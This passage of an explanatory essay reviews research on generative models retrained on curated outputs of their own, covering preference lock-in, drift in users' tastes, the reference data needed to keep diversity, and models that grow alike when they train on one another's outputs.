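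Going first does help when candidate sets are small. Suppose there are two styles, each party sees two candidates at a time, and each always picks its own style when it can. If the public's style has a share b, the owner's selection cuts it to b², and the public's selection then raises it to

1 − (1 − b²)².

This is less than b unless b is above 0.618, so the public's style dies out unless it starts with more than 61.8 per cent of outputs.

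The experiments don't isolate the effect of order. In one simulation, the owner favoured points inside one circle and the public those inside another. When the circles were apart, the points gathered in the part of the owner's circle that the public liked best, as the theorem predicts. But the owner was also more selective, picking 100 points from a dataset that started at 1,000 and kept growing, while the public picked 50 from 200.

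A second experiment used GPT-2 and preferences about response length. When the two parties' preferences did not overlap, the average length settled at around four words. The paper gives the owner's preferred range as one to three words in one place and three to four in another. Four words fits the theorem if the owner preferred three to four, but if the owner preferred one to three, it is a compromise that neither party wanted.

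Falahati and colleagues also prove that neither party can gain by misreporting its preferences. If the two rewards were added together, a party could gain this way. In the earlier example, an owner who exaggerated the reward for landscapes from 1 to 5 would raise the total for stormy landscapes to 6, twice the total for abstract paintings.

For a minority, the model's greatest limitation is that it assumes the public has only one taste. If that taste is the majority's, the minority depends on both the majority and the owner happening to share its favourites. The model also treats the owner's taste as independent of the public's. But real developers watch what users do, as OpenAI did when it trained on thumbs-up clicks, so the majority may influence both stages of selection.

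### Three properties that conflict

Falahati and colleagues prove that when the owner and the public have different favourites, the process can't have all three of these properties:

- Full coverage: outputs that only the owner likes best and outputs that only the public likes best both keep a share that stays above some minimum.
- Symmetric influence: exchanging the two parties' reward functions leaves the final result unchanged.
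- Independence from the starting model: any two starting models that can produce every output lead to the same result.

The theorem is presented as a limit on every process that repeatedly selects by Bradley-Terry choice. Pluralistic curation is a useful test of that claim because it draws one of the two tastes at random for each selection, so neither taste goes first.

In the simplest case, the process has all three properties. With two styles, very large candidate sets, equal selection weights and equal reward gaps, each style settles at half of the outputs, whatever its starting share. Exchanging the reward functions changes nothing, and both styles survive. The theorem therefore can't apply to every such process.

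The escape is only partial, because people are often indifferent between outputs. In their later paper on pluralistic curation, Falahati and colleagues prove that if each taste rewards all outputs in its favoured region equally, the starting model's proportions persist within that region. Suppose 90 per cent of a model's abstract paintings are geometric and 10 per cent are loose and gestural, and people who favour abstract art like both equally. The split stays at 90 to 10, whereas a different starting model might have led to an even split. A training filter that made gestural paintings rare would therefore have a lasting effect, even if abstract art as a whole kept its share.

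The starting model matters even more when candidate sets are small. With two candidates and equal selection weights, each style is chosen half the time when the two are compared, so their shares stay at their starting values.

A developer may not want symmetric influence. If the parties differ in size, it gives each member of the smaller party more influence than each member of the larger one, a drawback it shares with max-min rules.

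### Tastes that follow the model

Wei and colleagues allow users' tastes to change. They cite an experiment in which writing with a biased AI assistant shifted people's opinions on the topic, and evidence that AI assistance makes people's creative work more alike. If people come to like what a model shows them, their later choices will reinforce those outputs.

In their model, all users share one taste. A list of numbers describes each output's features, and a second list describes the taste. The reward is higher the better the two match, with a maximum of 1. Users select by Bradley-Terry choice, with each reward first multiplied by s, the sharpness of their choices. After each round, their taste moves toward the new model's average output:

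new taste = (1 − d) × old taste + d × average features of the outputs.

The drift rate d lies between 0 and 1.

Without reference data, any output can end up as the only one, with the users' taste matching it exactly. Wei and colleagues prove that an output will take over if it has a very large early lead. If the outputs have nothing in common, the proof covers only an output that starts with more than 87.5 per cent of the total and already nearly matches the users' taste.

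A two-style example shows that a smaller lead can be enough. Suppose style B makes up 20 per cent of outputs, all users give it a reward 0.2 higher than style A's, s is 1 and candidate sets are very large. If tastes stay fixed, style B overtakes style A in the seventh round and eventually takes over. With d at 0.01, this happens one round later. With d at 0.3, style B rises to 23.4 per cent in the first round, but by then users have seen so much of style A that they slightly prefer it. Style B then declines and disappears.

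By the end, every user prefers style A. They would say in a survey that they were satisfied, even though the style they all originally preferred is gone. Measuring satisfaction by group can therefore miss a loss if tastes change along with the outputs. Comparing the outputs with people's earlier choices would reveal it.

Wei and colleagues leave the case of several user groups for later work, but they sketch a version in which all groups see the same model and each group's tastes drift toward the model's average output. If the groups drift at the same rate d, their tastes must converge, because each round shrinks the difference between them by a fraction d. The difference halves in about 69 rounds when d is 0.01 and in about two when d is 0.3. This convergence also weakens the protection that pluralistic curation gives a minority. As tastes become more alike, leakage rises, and the minority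 needs closer to half of all selections for its style to survive.

Real people may resist such drift. They also form tastes outside the platform and sometimes tire of what they see too often. Wei and colleagues chose the drift rates in their experiments instead of measuring them, so the speed of any real convergence is unknown.

### How much reference data prevents lock-in

With enough reference data, the loop always reaches the same outcome, whatever the starting model and the users' initial taste. Wei and colleagues prove this when the reference share alpha satisfies

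(1 − alpha) × [2e^(2s) × (2 + e^(2s)) + 4s × e^(4s)] < 1.

At s = 1, reference data must make up more than 99.7 per cent of every training set. At s = 5, the value used in the paper's experiments, users' picks must make up less than one example in ten billion. The paper describes these constants as worst-case values, and its experiments tested much larger shares of synthetic data.

The two-style example gives a more realistic idea of the amount. Suppose the reference data contain equal numbers of each style, and let m be the leading style's share minus the other's. If the users' taste has caught up with the outputs, the reward gap is also m. For a small lead and a very large candidate set, selection then multiplies m by 1 + s/2, and mixing in reference data multiplies it by 1 − alpha. The lead dies away only if

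alpha > s / (s + 2).

The threshold share of reference data is one-third at s = 1 and 71 per cent at s = 5. Below it, the early leader stays ahead. At s = 1 with 20 per cent reference data, one style settles at about 81 per cent of outputs and the other at 19 per cent, and which one leads depends on the starting conditions. With 40 per cent reference data, both settle at half. If tastes were fixed, any positive share of reference data would lead to the same outcome from any starting conditions, so drift in tastes makes reference data more important.

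Wei and colleagues tested lock-in on an image generator trained on CIFAR-10. They set the users' initial taste to aeroplanes and the drift rate to 0.01. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of images to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When the initial taste was for cats, cats came to dominate instead. With 50 per cent reference data, aeroplanes levelled off at around half of the images. With 90 per cent reference data, all ten classes stayed close to equal for both initial tastes.

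These runs are better evidence about selection than about drift. At a rate of 0.01, users who initially wanted only aeroplanes still strongly preferred them after 20 rounds. Raising the rate to 0.3 slowed the takeover, because the outputs were varied at first and drew the users' taste away from aeroplanes. The runs with 90 per cent reference data also ended before the two tastes had converged, so they show that the data can outweigh differences in taste, but not that users would end up with the same taste.

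The takeover was also much slower than the theory predicts. With these settings, exact retraining would have raised aeroplanes to about 94 per cent in a single round. Each round fine-tuned the generator for only 1,000 steps, which probably explains most of the difference. A real platform might therefore have more time to notice a loss than the formulas suggest.

The results for text were similar but less regular. Wei and colleagues trained GPT-2 on AG News, a collection of news texts on four topics. When users preferred sport, sport made up more than 90 per cent of the output by the tenth round. But even when GPT-2 trained only on balanced reference data, it did not write about the topics equally often.

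### Choosing reference data at the lowest cost

Reference data can be expensive, especially for rare subjects or under-represented languages. Wei and colleagues therefore ask which reference data would keep chosen categories above a minimum share at the lowest cost. Calculating the loop's final outcome for every possible mixture would be difficult, so they plan for the worst case, in which users never pick the protected category. For clearly distinct categories, it is then enough that

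alpha × (category's share of the reference data) ≥ minimum share.

Reference data provide the same floor when tastes are fixed. The algorithm tries a range of values for alpha and uses linear programming to find the cheapest mixture that meets every minimum for each value. It then keeps the cheapest result.

In the CIFAR-10 test, users initially wanted aeroplanes, and the aim was to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8 per cent each. Wei and colleagues assigned each image a cost, from 1 for an aeroplane or car to 30 for a frog. The table shows the cost per round and the shares after 20 rounds.

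| Reference data | Cost | Frogs | Horses | Ships | Trucks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, all classes equal | 41,000 | 6.7% | 7.7% | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| 80%, all classes equal | 65,600 | 11.2% | 11.3% | 9.7% | 10.5% |
| 33%, chosen by the algorithm | 44,043 | 8.4% | 11.3% | 8.8% | 9.2% |

The algorithm met all four targets for a third less than the balanced mixture that also met them. Guaranteeing each protected class 8 per cent of a 5,000-image training set takes 400 images per class, so the algorithm bought those 1,600 images and almost nothing else. It also met a second set of targets, ranging from 5 per cent for frogs to 15 per cent for trucks.

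However, the cheapest reference data contained no birds, cats, deer or dogs. The algorithm protects only the categories on the developer's list and saves money by leaving the others out of the reference data. A minority taste may not match any category on the list, particularly if it concerns style more than subject. Wei and colleagues also warn that someone could use the method to filter content out, so developers should be open about what they choose to preserve.

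The method worked less well for text. Wei and colleagues aimed to keep world news at 15 per cent of GPT-2's output. With balanced data, GPT-2 had produced only 37.5 per cent as much world news as predicted, so they raised the target in the calculation to 40 per cent. World news still reached only 14.0 per cent, at a cost of 26,250. A balanced mixture with 50 per cent reference data reached 12.1 per cent at less than half that cost. A guarantee about the training data therefore extends to the outputs only if the model reproduces its data faithfully.

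### When more curation backfires

When a model learns only from its own outputs, adding more of its users' picks to the training data brings it closer to their taste. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* examines whether this remains true when two models exchange data. Each model trains on a mixture of real data, unselected synthetic data and selected outputs, some of which come from the other model. A model's alignment is the average reward its own users would give its outputs once repeated training has settled.

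More curation can lower alignment in two ways. The simpler one occurs when some of the selected data come from another model whose users have different tastes. Adding more data from the same sources then also adds more of what the model's own users dislike.

The second way is feedback between the models, which can turn an initial improvement into a loss. The paper illustrates this with a model that writes captions and a model that draws images. With the paper's numbers, however, part of the feedback grows by about 64 per cent each time it passes through both models, so training would never settle at the outcome the paper calculates.

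The same reversal can occur in a loop that does settle. Suppose users want vivid captions, and each round of selection adds one unit of vividness but removes one unit of detail. The captions affect the next images, which affect the next captions, so that before the next selection

vividness = 0.18 × previous vividness + 0.36 × previous detail,

detail = 0.36 × previous vividness + 0.72 × previous detail.

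If both start at zero, vividness is 1 after the first round. But less detailed captions lead to plainer images, which lead to even less detailed captions. Vividness falls below zero in the ninth round and settles at −0.8. Stronger selection would make the final loss larger. A developer who checked only the first few rounds would think selection had worked.

The paper proves that extra curation helps if the selected data push the model almost directly toward what its users want and the feedback doesn't distort that push too much. In a simulation with two simple statistical models, extra curation for one model improved its own alignment even when strong feedback reversed the effect of that curation on the other model.

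The main experiment used two CIFAR-10 generators, one with simulated users who preferred warm colours and one with simulated users who preferred cool ones. Half of each training set was real and half was selected. The researchers then added 2,000 selected images to the warm model's 8,000 training images. This improved the model's alignment with its users' taste when no more than 30 per cent of its selected data came from the cool model, but reduced it in a setting with a larger share. When both models took most of their selected data from each other, neither matched its users' taste well, and extra curation made little difference.

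This result is less surprising than the paper's title suggests. The added images came from the same mixture of sources as before, so many came from the cool model, and the researchers attribute the loss to this conflict. The experiment therefore shows that curation can harm a model's alignment when it brings in other people's taste, but not that the model's own users can do so through feedback alone.

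The effect on the cool model is more relevant to minorities. When it took all its selected data from the warm model, its images gradually turned warm, and adding more selected data to the warm model sped this up. A small community that builds its own model could have the same problem if it relies on popular images from a mainstream generator. It would do better to collect its own members' choices and record where each image came from.

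A test with language models shows how such changes can go unnoticed. One version of Qwen2.5-0.5B summarised long articles and another paraphrased short texts, and each trained only on data from the other. Each model's score on its own task hardly changed, but its score on the other model's kind of text improved. By the same logic, a benchmark made up of typical users' requests could miss a change in how a model handles a minority's requests.

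Real exchanges between models are more complicated than these experiments, which involved only two models and used colour rewards so simple that many images became almost a single colour. The researchers also knew exactly how much data came from each source. Developers who collect images from the web often don't know which model made them or whose taste selected them.

### Specialist models become less distinct

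Models can become alike even when nobody selects the data by preference. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, study networks of models that train on one another's outputs. Their examples include Orca, which was fine-tuned on responses from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and Phi-3, which relies heavily on text from larger models.

Suppose abstract paintings make up 90 per cent of a specialist generator's real data and 10 per cent of a mainstream generator's. Each trains half on its own real data and half on outputs drawn equally from the two generators. If they reproduce their training mix exactly, they settle at 70 and 30 per cent abstract paintings, which halves the difference between them. If the specialist instead takes all its synthetic data from the mainstream generator, which trains on none of the specialist's outputs, the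 specialist falls to 50 per cent and the mainstream generator stays at 10. The specialist then becomes less useful to people who like abstract paintings, without the mainstream generator becoming more useful to them.

Wei, Zhang and Zhang tested the effect with four CIFAR-10 generators whose real data contained different classes. The generators' outputs generally became more alike when they used more synthetic data or exchanged it more heavily. Measuring similarity can miss damage, however, because generators also become less alike when their images deteriorate in different ways.
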